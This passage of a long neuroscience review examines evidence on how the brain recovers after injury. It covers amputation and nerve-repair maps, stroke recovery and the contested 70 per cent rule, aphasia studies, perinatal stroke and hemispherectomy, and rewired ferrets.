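Part of the disagreement is about what "reorganisation" means. If a minor pathway becomes the main one, the brain is controlling the hand in a different way, and many neuroscientists would call that reorganisation. The substantive disagreement is over whether an area can learn a computation that it had no machinery for.

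### Replies, and evidence since 2023

The best counterexamples come from people blind from birth. Parts of their visual cortex respond to spoken language and arithmetic, and respond more to complex grammar and harder sums. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but object that unmasking does not seem enough to explain these responses, because language and arithmetic have little in common with vision. They also note that people with more activity in this region do better on grammar tests. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, go further, arguing that young cortex can develop a wide range of functions.

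Xiao and colleagues do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation, and they still use the word "reorganisation" in a looser, descriptive sense. Their objection is still serious, because a region whose activity tracks the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is hard to describe as seeing by other means. But it concerns brains that developed without sight, so we can infer little from it about an adult whose motor cortex has already specialised.

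Experiments on mice with strokes are closer to the monkey work, and several of them link new maps to better recovery. In *Homotopic contralesional excitation suppresses spontaneous circuit repair and global network reconnections*, researchers repeatedly stimulated the uninjured side of the brain after a stroke. By the fourth week, untreated mice were again using both forelimbs about equally, while stimulated mice still favoured one and formed less of a new map. *CREB controls cortical circuit plasticity and functional recovery after stroke* reports that increasing the amount of a protein called CREB in the motor cortex sped up recovery and helped the forepaw's sensory map to move.

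The new maps may not have caused the recovery, since CREB and repeated stimulation each affect neurons in many ways and could have changed the map and the behaviour separately. Lesion size causes a similar problem in *Early changes in spatiotemporal dynamics of remapped circuits and global networks*. Mice whose new paw map formed close to the stroke recovered better than mice with scattered activity across both hemispheres, but they also had smaller strokes, which could easily explain both the location of the map and the better recovery.

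Two recent studies of people mostly support Makin and Krakauer's view. Earlier researchers had compared amputees with other people. *Stable Cortical Body Maps Before and After Arm Amputation* (2025), which Makin co-wrote, instead followed three adults from before their amputation until up to five years after it. Moving the phantom hand activated the cortex much as moving the real hand had, and the map of the lips had not spread into the hand area. The sample was small, but each person could be compared with themselves before the operation.

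Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, scanned 21 patients whose surgeons had repaired a cut nerve in the hand, and compared them with 30 healthy people. The patients' finger maps were altered, especially around the middle finger. Weber and colleagues think this is probably because nerve fibres had regrown to the wrong places in the hand, sending scrambled input to a stable cortex. They found no credible link between the altered maps and how well the patients could use or feel with the hand. Unexpectedly, individual maps of the uninjured hand were also less typical than those of healthy people, which misdirected nerve fibres cannot easily explain.

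### Moving as before, or getting by

Brain scans of people recovering from a stroke have given mixed results. *A Narrative Review of Stroke of Cortical Hand Knob Area* describes patients who used premotor and other areas more after damage to the motor cortex. Some of these reports are very small, and one covers only two patients. Almost nobody has a brain scan shortly before a stroke, so researchers often cannot tell whether a patient's brain activity has changed or already differed from other people's. Makin and Krakauer give more weight to studies that scanned the same patients repeatedly for up to a year. Those patients regained a good deal of hand function with no significant change in the activity of the motor areas or in the connections between them.

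A researcher has to establish that these patients recovered before asking how. A person who cannot straighten an arm may reach a cup by leaning forward from the waist. Cirstea and Levin (2000), in *Compensatory strategies for reaching in stroke*, recorded patients doing this even for objects within arm's length. Leaning is compensation, whereas true recovery would mean the arm moves as it used to.

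Many tests count only successes. In *Parvalbumin interneurons regulate rehabilitation-induced functional recovery after stroke*, mice with damage to the motor cortex practised more than 800 reaches a day, and after three weeks they succeeded as often as before. Their success rate does not show whether they were using their old grasp or a new one. The pellet counts in monkeys have the same limitation.

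Neurologists therefore often use the Fugl-Meyer scale, which scores a patient's arm from 0 to 66. Patients have to make particular movements, such as extending the elbow without moving the shoulder, and get no credit for reaching a goal another way. The scale is imperfect because a trained observer judges the movements by eye and patients with mild weakness soon reach the top score.

### The 70 per cent rule

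In 2008, Prabhakaran, Zarahn and colleagues reported a striking regularity in Fugl-Meyer scores, in *Inter-individual variability in the capacity for motor recovery after ischemic stroke*. Krakauer was one of them. Most patients regained about 70 per cent of what they had lost by around three months after the stroke:

points regained ≈ 0.7 × (66 − first score)

A patient who scored 26 in the first days had lost 40 points, so the rule predicted that they would regain 28 and reach 54. Other groups found similar figures in patients receiving different amounts of therapy. The rule therefore seemed to describe a biological process that depended little on treatment.

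But a substantial minority of patients do not fit the rule. Most of them have very low scores at the start and recover far less than 70 per cent, although other patients with equally low scores recover well. Byblow, Stinear and colleagues (2015), in *Proportional recovery after stroke depends on corticomotor integrity*, separated the two groups by placing a magnetic coil over the motor cortex and checking whether a pulse made the muscles of the weak arm twitch. Patients who responded followed the rule, because enough of the pathway from cortex to spinal cord had survived, while those who did not respond generally did not follow it. This agrees with Makin and Krakauer's emphasis on surviving pathways.

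In 2019 two groups attacked the statistics. They were Hope, Friston and colleagues, in *Recovery after stroke: not so proportional after all?*, and Hawe, Scott and Dukelow, in *Taking Proportional Out of Stroke Recovery*. The usual evidence for the rule was a high correlation between the points patients had lost and the points they regained. Both numbers are calculated from the first score, so they tend to rise and fall together whatever the patients do. Four invented patients are enough to show the effect:

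| Patient | First score | Later score | Points lost (66 − first) | Points regained (later − first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 56 | 46 | 36 |
| C | 30 | 56 | 36 | 26 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 26 | 20 |

The correlation between first and later scores is exactly zero, so a patient's first score does not help predict the later one. Yet the correlation between points lost and points regained is 0.98. This second correlation becomes more misleading when later scores vary much less than first scores, and the scale's maximum of 66 limits how much later scores can vary.

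This explains the high correlation but not the figure of 70 per cent, because a line through these four patients has a slope of 1. Excluding certain patients can produce a slope near 0.7. Suppose patients regain a random share of what they lost, with every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, so that the average is 50 per cent. If a researcher excludes the 40 per cent of patients who recovered least as "non-fitters", the rest have regained between 40 and 100 per cent, or 70 per cent on average. Hawe and colleagues found with simulated patients that the standard analysis could make random recovery look proportional.

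There is a fairer test. Rearranging the rule gives

later score ≈ 46.2 + 0.3 × first score

so two patients who start 30 points apart should end about 9 points apart. A real proportional process would leave this small trace in the later scores, though measurement error and the top of the scale could easily blur it.

In *Bringing proportional recovery into proportion*, Bonkhoff, Hope and colleagues (2020) reanalysed data from 385 patients in six studies, using a method designed to avoid the problem at the top of the scale. Among the patients that researchers would usually count as fitters, a combination of proportional recovery and a constant gain explained 32 per cent of the variation in recovery, compared with more than 80 per cent in earlier reports. When they included all patients, the best model showed more improvement in those with more spared function, the opposite of what proportional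 recovery predicts.

Defenders of the rule have accepted the criticism of the simple correlation. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), again including Krakauer, used methods intended to avoid that problem. They still found a real association between the first score and later improvement across several sets of patients, and the rule did better than the alternatives they tried. The dispute is now about how strong the relationship is and which patients it covers. Doctors still cannot reliably predict from the first score alone whether a severely affected patient's hand will recover, and a test of the surviving pathway is more useful for that.

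## Speech after a left-hemisphere stroke in adults

According to Stefaniak, Geranmayeh and Lambon Ralph (2022), in *The multidimensional nature of aphasia recovery post-stroke*, at least a third of strokes cause aphasia, the loss or impairment of language, and at least 40 per cent of those affected have long-term difficulties. Most patients improve to some extent. Their recovery is harder to explain than the monkeys' recovery of grip, because no other animal has language and researchers can't give a recovered patient a second lesion as an experiment. Researchers mostly compare brain scans, and occasionally learn from a patient who has a second stroke.

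### Recovery over the first year

One of the most detailed accounts of recovery comes from a project at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which published its main results in 2023. *Aphasia Recovery After Stroke* (Wilson, Entrup and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. The researchers tested 334 patients within five days of a left-hemisphere stroke. They tried to test the 218 who had aphasia again after one month, three months and a year, and sorted the patients into 13 groups, each with similar damage.

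Patients with damage confined to the frontal lobe recovered well. More surprisingly, so did most patients whose frontal damage extended into the parietal or temporal lobe, and most with fairly small temporal or parietal lesions. Moderate or severe aphasia often persisted only when the stroke had destroyed most of the area supplied by the middle cerebral artery, which covers much of the side of the hemisphere, or had caused extensive damage around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes.

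Neurologists have associated Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, with speech production since the 1860s. *Aphasia and aphasia recovery* (Wilson and Fridriksson, 2019) cites 1976 work by Mohr showing that damage confined to this area does not cause lasting Broca's aphasia, the slow, effortful speech attributed to such damage. The lasting form follows much larger lesions.

The Vanderbilt researchers scored language from 0 to 10, with 8.9 as the cut-off for aphasia. Levy, Entrup and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate lesion symptom mapping for predicting trajectories of recovery from aphasia*, analysed all but one of the same 218 patients, who averaged 5.8 in the first days. Eighteen were too severely affected to take the test at first and were counted as 0. A month later those eighteen averaged 4.9, with scores ranging from 0 to 8.05.

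Improvement slows after the first month. Kasdan, Walljasper and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal functional neuroimaging of recovery from aphasia in the first year*, scanned 61 patients from the project more than once. Average scores were 7.2 at one month, 7.8 at three months and 8.1 at a year.

Levy and colleagues also tested how well a computer model trained on the other patients' data could predict each patient's score. The figures below are the share of the variation in scores that the model predicted, where 0 means no better than guessing the average for every patient.

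| Time after stroke | Predicted from lesion size and background | Predicted from lesion location as well |
|---|---|---|
| First days | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1 month | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 3 months | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Knowing a lesion's location as well as its size doubled the accuracy of the predictions for one year. Size alone would have been enough if the language areas were interchangeable, as Lashley thought large regions of rat cortex were. Location may matter less at first because diaschisis disturbs areas that look intact on a map of the lesion. The comparison over time is rough, however, because only 74 of the 217 patients took the test at one year.

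### Four explanations

Patients with aphasia could recover because the surviving language areas of the left hemisphere take on more language processing. Tissue around the lesion that previously contributed little to language could also take part, as could the right-hemisphere areas that mirror the damaged ones. Patients could also rely on general-purpose control regions, which become active in almost any demanding task.

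Language may also improve when blood flow returns to brain tissue that a blocked artery had left with enough blood to survive but too little to work. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood* (Hillis, 2025) describes two patients in whom this happened. After doctors restored the flow, the tissue became active again during a language task.

Before brain scanners existed, the most popular explanation for recovery was that the right hemisphere took over speech. A 1995 German study seemed to confirm this when it found more right-hemisphere activity in six people who had recovered from aphasia, but another German group soon argued that the best recoveries depended on the left hemisphere working again. Wilson and Schneck (2020) reviewed the research that followed in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*. They found 86 studies with at least six patients each,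 containing 561 relevant analyses, and identified three faults in much of this work.

The first fault was that the tasks were harder for the patients than for the healthy people. Struggling or guessing changes brain activity by itself, so extra activity in a control region may reflect effort and contribute nothing to recovery.

Many studies also used an unsuitable control task. To find language areas, researchers subtract the brain activity during a control task from the activity during a language task. They should first check that this difference picks out the left hemisphere's language areas in healthy people, because for many common pairs of tasks it does not. If healthy people show activity on both sides, activity on the right side of a patient's brain is not evidence that language has moved there.

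The third fault was that many studies did not properly correct their statistics for the number of points they tested. A scan measures tens of thousands of points. A researcher who tests 50,000 of them, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, should expect 50 false alarms.

Wilson and Schneck's review supported few claims. Patients have less activity than healthy people in the left-hemisphere language areas, and patients with more activity there tend to have better language. The same may be true of one region in the right temporal lobe. Wilson and Schneck found only modest and equivocal evidence that patients make extra use of the right hemisphere, and no compelling evidence that they use new left-hemisphere areas or rely more on general-purpose regions.

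### Activity that predicts the outcome

In *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* (2026), Schneck, Levy and colleagues tried to avoid all three faults. Stephen Wilson co-wrote this study, the review and the Vanderbilt papers, so much of the recent evidence comes from one group. The researchers scanned 70 people about three months or more after a stroke that had caused aphasia, and 45 healthy people. In the scanner, participants saw two words and pressed a button if the words belonged together. In the control task, they pressed it if two strings of invented letters were identical. Each task became harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after a mistake.

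The adjustment did not fully equalise the difficulty. Patients got 77 per cent of the word pairs right and healthy people 89 per cent, although the patients had easier pairs. But greater difficulty usually increases activity in these areas, and the patients had less activity there than healthy people. The main results also held when the researchers took accuracy into account.

Lesions and background information, such as age and education, explained 66.5 per cent of the differences between the patients' language scores. Adding activity in three regions, the left posterior temporal, right posterior temporal and left frontal, raised this to 76.8 per cent. To express how much each region contributed, Schneck and colleagues used a measure called f²:

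f² = (R² with the region − R² without it) / (1 − R² with the region)

R² is the share of the differences that a statistical model explains, so the formula divides the share that the region adds by the share that the full model leaves unexplained, which was 23.2 per cent. Left posterior temporal activity explained 3.6 percentage points that nothing else in the model could, and 3.6 / 23.2 is about 0.15. For right posterior temporal activity, the result is 1.9 / 23.2, or about 0.08. By convention, 0.02 is a small effect, 0.15 a medium one and 0.35 a large one.

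These figures measure only what each region adds when the others are already in the model. When each region is added first instead, the left temporal region explains 8.2 points, the right temporal 3.7 and the left frontal 3.2, a total of 15.1. Together they explain only 10.3, because patients with high activity in one region often have high activity in another. Left frontal activity did not contribute significantly once the temporal regions were in the model.

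Patients may need a region even if its f² is low. If all 70 patients relied on the right temporal lobe equally, its activity would not distinguish good recoveries from poor ones, and its f² would be close to zero.

Two patients illustrate the result for the left temporal lobe. Both had large frontal and parietal lesions in much the same places, and the stroke had spared the posterior temporal region in both. One had strong activity there during the word task and scored 7.9, while the other had almost none and scored 1.8, a difference that lesion maps could not have predicted.

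Schneck and colleagues offer several explanations. Activity may show more accurately than a lesion map how much of the region still works. Intact tissue may be inactive because of diaschisis or poor blood supply. The surviving region may have learned to perform some functions of the damaged ones, but a study that scans people once cannot show this. The cause may also lie elsewhere, since a patient who has trouble controlling attention might fail to engage a healthy language area.

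Activity in the right temporal lobe was lower in patients than in healthy people, which suggests diaschisis. Patients with more activity there still did better than their lesions and left-hemisphere activity would predict, so Schneck and colleagues think this activity itself helps. But if the other measures miss some of the left-hemisphere damage, right temporal activity could predict the outcome only because it reflects that damage. The researchers also think the patients probably differed before their strokes, because most had right temporal activity within the healthy range. In their view, some people already have a right hemisphere that is better at language, and it helps them when the left is damaged.

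The study found no support for the other explanations. Activity in the right frontal lobe did not predict outcomes, and general-purpose regions were no more active in patients than in healthy people. The researchers did not examine the tissue around each lesion separately, but Hillis cites a study of 82 patients and 82 healthy people that found no sign that such tissue took part.

Kasdan and colleagues scanned patients repeatedly as their language returned, and found a larger response in part of the left frontal lobe at three months than at one month. They found no significant change after that, although the patients' language kept improving. They concluded that the changes in activity were too modest to account for the recovery. A region may work better without becoming more active, as the mouse neurons in the last section became more reliable without increasing in number. Much of the recovery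 had also taken place before the first scan.

### What averages hide

Hillis, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, objects to averaging scans from different patients at all. If five patients recover by using the right hemisphere more and five by using the left more, the average will show a modest increase on both sides, which none of the ten patients had. Noppeney and colleagues had warned of the same problem when they described degenerate systems that differ from person to person.

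Hillis's cases vary widely. One man had a stroke in the left thalamus that left his language cortex intact. A month later he named pictures slowly but accurately, with little activity in the left temporal lobe and more in the right. By three months the left temporal lobe was active again and he had regained his speed, as one would expect if diaschisis had faded. Another man had a massive left-hemisphere stroke that at first took away almost all his language. Three years later he scored in the normal range on a standard test and read aloud without mistakes. While he read, an area low in his right temporal lobe became active, but the matching area on the left did not.

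Two women of similar age had very similar damage to Broca's area. Three days after their strokes, one made no mistakes on a spelling task and had activity in both hemispheres. The other got 80 per cent right and had activity only in the left hemisphere. This counts against a common view that right-hemisphere activity indicates poor recovery.

These cases show that recovery can look different from one brain to another, but not how common each pattern is, because Hillis chose them to illustrate the range. Activity in a region also doesn't prove that the recovered ability depends on it. The man who recovered his reading may have needed his right temporal lobe, but showing that would have required silencing it.

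Schneck and colleagues avoid part of the problem by relating each patient's activity to that patient's own score, and Hillis accepts that such correlations can be informative. But a mechanism that matters in only a few patients will barely affect a correlation across 70 patients. Schneck and colleagues may also have understated the right hemisphere's role by excluding anyone with compelling evidence of right-hemisphere dominance for language. Levy and colleagues excluded one patient on similar grounds, because an extensive left-hemisphere lesion had caused only mild aphasia. These exclusions are sensible in a study of the typical brain, but they remove some of the people in whom the right hemisphere might matter most.

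Abilities within one patient can also recover separately. Stefaniak and colleagues tested 26 people with mild or moderate aphasia two weeks and four months after a stroke, and reduced 16 measures to three underlying abilities: fluency, the handling of speech sounds, and a combination of word meaning and reasoning. Patients who improved most in one did not tend to improve most in the others, and each kind of improvement was associated with changes in different brain regions. The researchers checked their results against patients' starting scores because of the statistical problem that critics had found in the 70 per cent rule. However, they left out every part of the brain in which any patient had a lesion. This excluded much of the left hemisphere, so the study provides little evidence about the areas that seem to matter most.

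### Losing speech twice

The most direct evidence that the right hemisphere can take over language comes from people who recover their language after left-hemisphere damage, then lose it again after damage to the right. The most famous case is a ten-year-old boy whom the London physician Thomas Barlow described in 1877. Children often recover from strokes in ways that adults do not, but neurologists also applied the case to adults.

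In Barlow's account, the boy suddenly lost his speech and the use of his right side, but his speech had returned by the tenth day. About four months after the first attack, he lost his speech again, along with the use of his left side. This time his speech did not return, and he died within two months. The post-mortem showed damage in matching places on the two sides of the brain. According to *Does the right hemisphere take over after damage to Broca's area?* (2003), the damage on the left affected Broca's area and the neighbouring cortex that controls the face. In 1897 the physician Byrom Bramwell wrote that the case "conclusively proves" that the other hemisphere had taken over.

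In *The validity of Barlow's 1877 case of acquired childhood aphasia*, Hellal and Lorch (2007) compared the published report with the hospital's notes. The notes record only that speech "began to return" on the tenth day. The boy's mother said he sometimes got names wrong and did not always seem to understand. Her account is the only evidence of his recovery, since neither Barlow nor the senior physician saw him until after the second attack. The notes also describe the two lesions as different in size.

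In hospital, he seems to have lost control of his mouth and tongue but kept much of his language. He could not speak, but he nodded in answer to questions, showed his age on the doctor's fingers and wrote his name. He also had trouble swallowing, could not purse his lips, and let liquids run out of his mouth. Barlow himself read the case this way. He thought that either hemisphere could move these muscles, so a patient would lose control of them permanently only if both sides were damaged. The case is therefore better evidence of degeneracy in the control of the mouth than of the right hemisphere taking over language.

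Wilson and Schneck mention patients who had recovered from aphasia but developed it again after a right-hemisphere stroke, or for a few minutes when doctors anaesthetised the right hemisphere. Hillis describes a woman whose naming improved after doctors used magnetic pulses to suppress part of her right frontal lobe. The improvement lasted at least two months. Three months after the treatment, she had a right-hemisphere stroke and her aphasia got worse. So one part of her right hemisphere seems to have been interfering with her language while other parts were helping.

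In another study that Hillis reports, researchers scanned 11 patients while they matched words to drawings. Eight had activity in both the left frontal language area and its right-hemisphere counterpart, and three had it only on the left. The researchers then suppressed the right-hemisphere area with magnetic pulses. Five of the eight patients with activity on both sides became slower or made more mistakes on a task involving word meaning, but none of the three with activity only on the left did. Because some patients were unaffected, it is less likely that the pulses simply distracted them.

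This is the best evidence here that some adults depend on the right hemisphere after a stroke, but it doesn't show that the right hemisphere took on a new role. The right hemisphere also contributes to language in healthy people, so damage there might have impaired these patients' language even if the left hemisphere had been intact. A full double-lesion test would compare them with people who had only the right-hemisphere damage. Sudden interference can also make a region seem more important than it is, as it did in the rats and finches.

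### Switching routes and learning

Victorian physicians who believed that the right hemisphere took over speech disagreed about how this happened. Samuel Wilks compared it to learning to write with the left hand after losing the use of the right, which would make it a slow process of what is now called relearning. William Gowers thought the right hemisphere could compensate "with great readiness", which fits what is now called unmasking, where an ability that was already present emerges after the damage.

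Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, showed how both could occur in one system. They built a computer model that could repeat words by two routes, a normal one and a less used alternative. When they completely disconnected the normal route and left the other intact, the model switched to the alternative. When they partly damaged both routes, long-run performance over 1,000 trials was much worse. They also limited how much the routes could learn from experience, to separate recovery that depends on learning from recovery that needs only a change of route.

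The simulation suggests that losing all of one route can do less harm than losing part of both. This may help explain why patients in the Vanderbilt project recovered well from localized damage in many different places, and poorly from widespread damage. But the researchers built the second route for repeating words into the model, so the simulation shows only what would follow if the brain has one.

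### What does not come back

Some patients may recover well because a small lesion left enough of the original system intact, not because of degeneracy. The patients who performed worse when researchers suppressed the right frontal lobe come closest to showing degeneracy, as Price and Friston's argument about double damage would suggest.

Degeneracy may also explain why some abilities recover better than others. Wilson and colleagues found that the understanding of single words returned fairly quickly, whereas reading and the understanding of complicated sentences took longer. They suspect that many parts of the language network can support some abilities, while others need specialised cortex. The 70 patients whom Schneck and colleagues scanned show a similar pattern in their average scores out of 10:

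| Ability | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding words | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Understanding sentences | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Finding words | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Reading | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Forming grammatical sentences | 6.9 | 9.9 |

Someone who tested only whether these patients understood single words would conclude that they had almost recovered. Even a broad standard test, the Western Aphasia Battery, can miss slight difficulties with language. *Subtle language deficits in WAB-recovered patients at 12 months after left-hemisphere stroke* describes people who still had such difficulties a year after their stroke, although they scored as recovered on that test.

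Severe deficits last longest after extensive damage around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, where other structures seem least able to substitute. Even then, a patient's condition may still change after the first year. In a study separate from the work on the 70 per cent rule, Hope and colleagues twice tested how well 28 patients could name objects, beginning more than a year after their strokes. Their naming was still changing, and the changes were associated with structural changes in the intact right hemisphere.

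## Children who lose language areas or a whole hemisphere

Adults who lose most of the left hemisphere's language areas usually have lasting aphasia, but babies who lose the same areas around birth can grow up to speak and understand normally. The damage destroys tissue where language would probably have developed, but a newborn has not yet learned any words or grammar, and can learn them with the remaining cortex. An adult has to recover an ability that depended on the lost tissue, after the rest of the cortex has specialised.

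Newport, Landau and colleagues describe in *Revisiting Lenneberg's Hypotheses About Early Developmental Plasticity* how Basser in 1962 and Lenneberg in 1967 gathered case histories to support this idea. Later studies differed on how well such children learn language and which parts of the brain they use, probably in part because many of these studies mixed children with quite different injuries.

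### Strokes around birth

Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, tested a more uniform group of 15 people aged 9 to 26. Each had had a stroke around birth that damaged at least a third of the cortex in the area supplied by the left middle cerebral artery. The comparison group was 12 of the participants' healthy siblings.

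In the scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. In the control task, they heard the sentences backwards and pressed the button if there was a beep at the end. All 12 siblings had more language activity on the left. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants had more on the right, in frontal and temporal areas that mirror the usual language areas on the left. The exception was one of the two people with the smallest strokes.

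The stroke participants answered 95 per cent of the questions in the scanner correctly and their siblings 97 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Outside the scanner, they did about as well as their siblings on three of four language tests, including one with complicated sentences. On the fourth, a very easy comprehension test, they scored 98 per cent and their siblings 99.7 per cent, a statistically significant difference. But with groups this small, a difference in averages has to reach about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate deficit.

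Newport and colleagues also chose tests that required little memorising or problem-solving, because the stroke participants had slower processing and slightly weaker short-term memory. That makes sense in a study of language itself, but school and everyday conversation often require more of both.

Unlike in adults, neither the location nor the size of the lesion predicted language ability or brain activity, except perhaps in the smallest strokes. Several participants had enough healthy tissue on the left to support part of the language network, yet the whole network had developed on the right. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization* found that, among four-year-olds who had left-hemisphere strokes around birth, those whose language pathways were stronger on the right had better language ability.

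### Words and faces with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop severe epileptic seizures. Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues studied how such patients recognize words and faces. The left hemisphere is usually better at recognizing words, and the right at recognizing faces. The patients were five and a half years old on average when they had surgery, according to an interview with Granovetter and Behrmann in Pitt Med's *Overheard*.

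The patients judged pairs of words or faces correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, according to the National Eye Institute's *Word and face recognition can be adequately supported with half a brain* (2022). It made no difference which hemisphere they had left. People with two hemispheres seem to have averaged 96 per cent, the figure in Medical Xpress' *Adults who, as children, had half their brain removed* (2022). The patients therefore did well for people with half a brain, but with up to five times as many mistakes as normal. Guessing whether two faces were the same would be right about half the time, so 80 per cent is less impressive than it sounds.

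In a second experiment, the words and faces appeared to the left or right of centre. An image on either side goes first to the opposite hemisphere. Medical Xpress reports that the patients did as well as the comparison group for words on the left and faces on the right, which go first to the hemisphere that is usually weaker at recognising them. This suggests that each hemisphere can normally do some of the other's work. The comparison is imperfect because healthy people can pass the image across to their better hemisphere.

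Most children are only beginning to read at five and a half but have recognised faces for years. If it mattered greatly whether a child had already acquired an ability, patients should have done better with words than with faces, but their scores were about the same. However, age at surgery is a poor measure of age at damage, because the seizures, or the disease behind them, may have disrupted the hemisphere for years. The other hemisphere could have begun to take over before the operation.

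Smaller operations can also leave deficits. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System* reports that patients who had lost visual cortex on one side in childhood had difficulty with faces and objects, but as a group had no specific difficulty with words. The paper suggests that people normally use both hemispheres for faces and objects, but mainly the left for words, so one intact hemisphere is enough for reading.

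### A frontal lobe that does arithmetic but not language

In 2016 a woman in her fifties wrote to a scientist at MIT to say that she had an interesting brain. Doctors had discovered when she was 25 that she had no left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022) call her EG in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas*. She has a graduate degree and learned Russian well enough to dream in it. Her verbal IQ was 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people's, and she answered 99 per cent of the questions on a grammar test correctly.

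The researchers compared EG's brain activity while she read sentences with her activity while she read lists of invented words. She had a complete language network in her right hemisphere, much like the left-hemisphere network in 145 comparison participants. Her left frontal lobe was intact, but it did not respond more to sentences than to invented words in either 2016 or 2019. In most people, the frontal lobe on the side that is weaker at language still responds somewhat.

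EG's left frontal lobe did respond normally when she switched from easy sums to harder ones, so it was healthy and could support demanding thought. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas develop only if the same side of the brain has temporal language areas. Connections from EG's right hemisphere were apparently not enough for language areas to develop in her left frontal lobe.

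This conclusion rests on one person, and one of the two statistical tests fell just short of significance in her first session. A few comparison participants with intact temporal lobes also had no frontal response on their weaker side, so a missing temporal lobe may not be the only cause.

Li, Kean and colleagues (2023) found that EG reads normally but has no specialised response to words in the left-hemisphere area where most readers have one, or in the matching area on the right. This looks like a case of degeneracy.

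### Flexible cortex or a capable right hemisphere

Young cortex may be flexible enough to take on almost any role, or the right hemisphere may start with a capacity for language that normally declines as the left becomes dominant.

Scans showed that almost all the stroke participants used the same areas for language. This is evidence against the strongest form of the first explanation, that any healthy cortex can learn language, because different children should then have ended up using different areas. Newport and colleagues conclude that only the frontal and temporal areas of the two hemispheres can take on language. EG's case suggests that these areas also need the right connections, since EG's left frontal lobe lacked them and did not handle language as that area normally does.

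Newport's group favours the second explanation. In their view, young children process sentences on both sides of the brain, and the right hemisphere's share declines over the first years of life. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing* reports that faint language activity persists in the adult right hemisphere, in areas that mirror the main ones on the left.

A much larger study challenges this account. Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, scanned 273 children aged 4 to 16 and 107 adults while they listened to stories or similar sounds without meaning. One of their measures was a lateralization index, based on the number of small volumes of brain that responded to language on each side:

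index = (left − right) / (left + right)

If 300 volumes respond on the left and 100 on the right, the index is 200 / 400, or 0.5. Equal numbers give 0. By this measure and two others, the bias to the left did not increase with age, and children aged four to six already had about as much as adults. The right hemisphere's response to language grew during childhood, whereas the receding account predicts a decline.

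Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues think earlier studies went wrong by asking children to judge sentences. Young children find this hard, so general-purpose regions on both sides of the brain may have been more active. Newport's stroke study used the same kind of task, but the objection matters less for that study because the stroke participants answered almost as accurately as their siblings, and because EG had a similar right-sided network when she only had to read.

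The receding account could still be true of younger children, since four-year-olds already speak in sentences. Alternatively, the right hemisphere might become less able to take over because its language-capable areas are increasingly used for other tasks, such as interpreting tone of voice or other people's thoughts. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

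### Ferrets that detected light with auditory cortex

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer extend their argument to infants. They point out that the right hemisphere responds to language in healthy adults, that some healthy people use mainly the right hemisphere for language, and that children with right-hemisphere strokes also have language problems. They therefore see early recovery as a shift in balance between two hemispheres that were both involved in language from the start. But adults have a right hemisphere too, and it seldom restores their language fully. So a baby's right hemisphere must mainly have a capacity to learn language, which becomes an ability only through years of learning.

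A series of experiments on ferrets is harder to explain as a change of balance. Researchers operated on one-day-old ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, and visual signals then reached the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, patches of this cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and its internal wiring also resembled that of visual cortex.

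In 2000, von Melchner and colleagues tested whether the ferrets used these signals. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to light and sound. The ferrets could still recognise light on the affected side after the researchers destroyed its normal visual relay. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost most of their ability to detect light there but could still detect sound. The double lesion is convincing evidence that the ferrets depended on auditory cortex to detect light.

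Makin and Krakauer accept that the rewired auditory cortex had a new input and a new pattern of responses. They object that the ferrets only had to detect light, so the experiment did not show that the ferrets used the map of angles. Auditory cortex already detects signals, and its basic circuitry resembles that of visual cortex. Von Melchner and colleagues had themselves suggested that sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the result would extend to an area built differently, such as the prefrontal cortex. The philosophical paper *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* adds that the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, so auditory cortex was not a full substitute.

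The best reply comes from a theory that Xiao and colleagues describe in their review of blindness. According to this theory, an area's role depends on the information it receives, which in turn depends on its connections, so young cortex is flexible only within the limits of its wiring. The theory would lead us to expect the ferret result, in which a new input led auditory cortex to build a map that it would never normally have. Makin and Krakauer are right that nobody showed the ferrets using the map, but the ferrets may have been able to, since this wasn't tested. The theory also fits EG, whose left frontal lobe lacked its usual input from the temporal lobe.

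The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may develop some of its organisation for language without the usual input from the cortex. Each side of the cerebellum connects mainly to the opposite side of the cortex. In *The cerebellum specializes for language*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) found an area specialised for language in the right side of EG's cerebellum, although her left cortex does not respond to language. They also scanned a 14-year-old girl who was born without a left hemisphere and has normal language. The right side of her cerebellum responded to stories in much the usual pattern. The evidence from the girl is weaker, because the researchers compared stories with a resting baseline, so some of the response could have been to sound.

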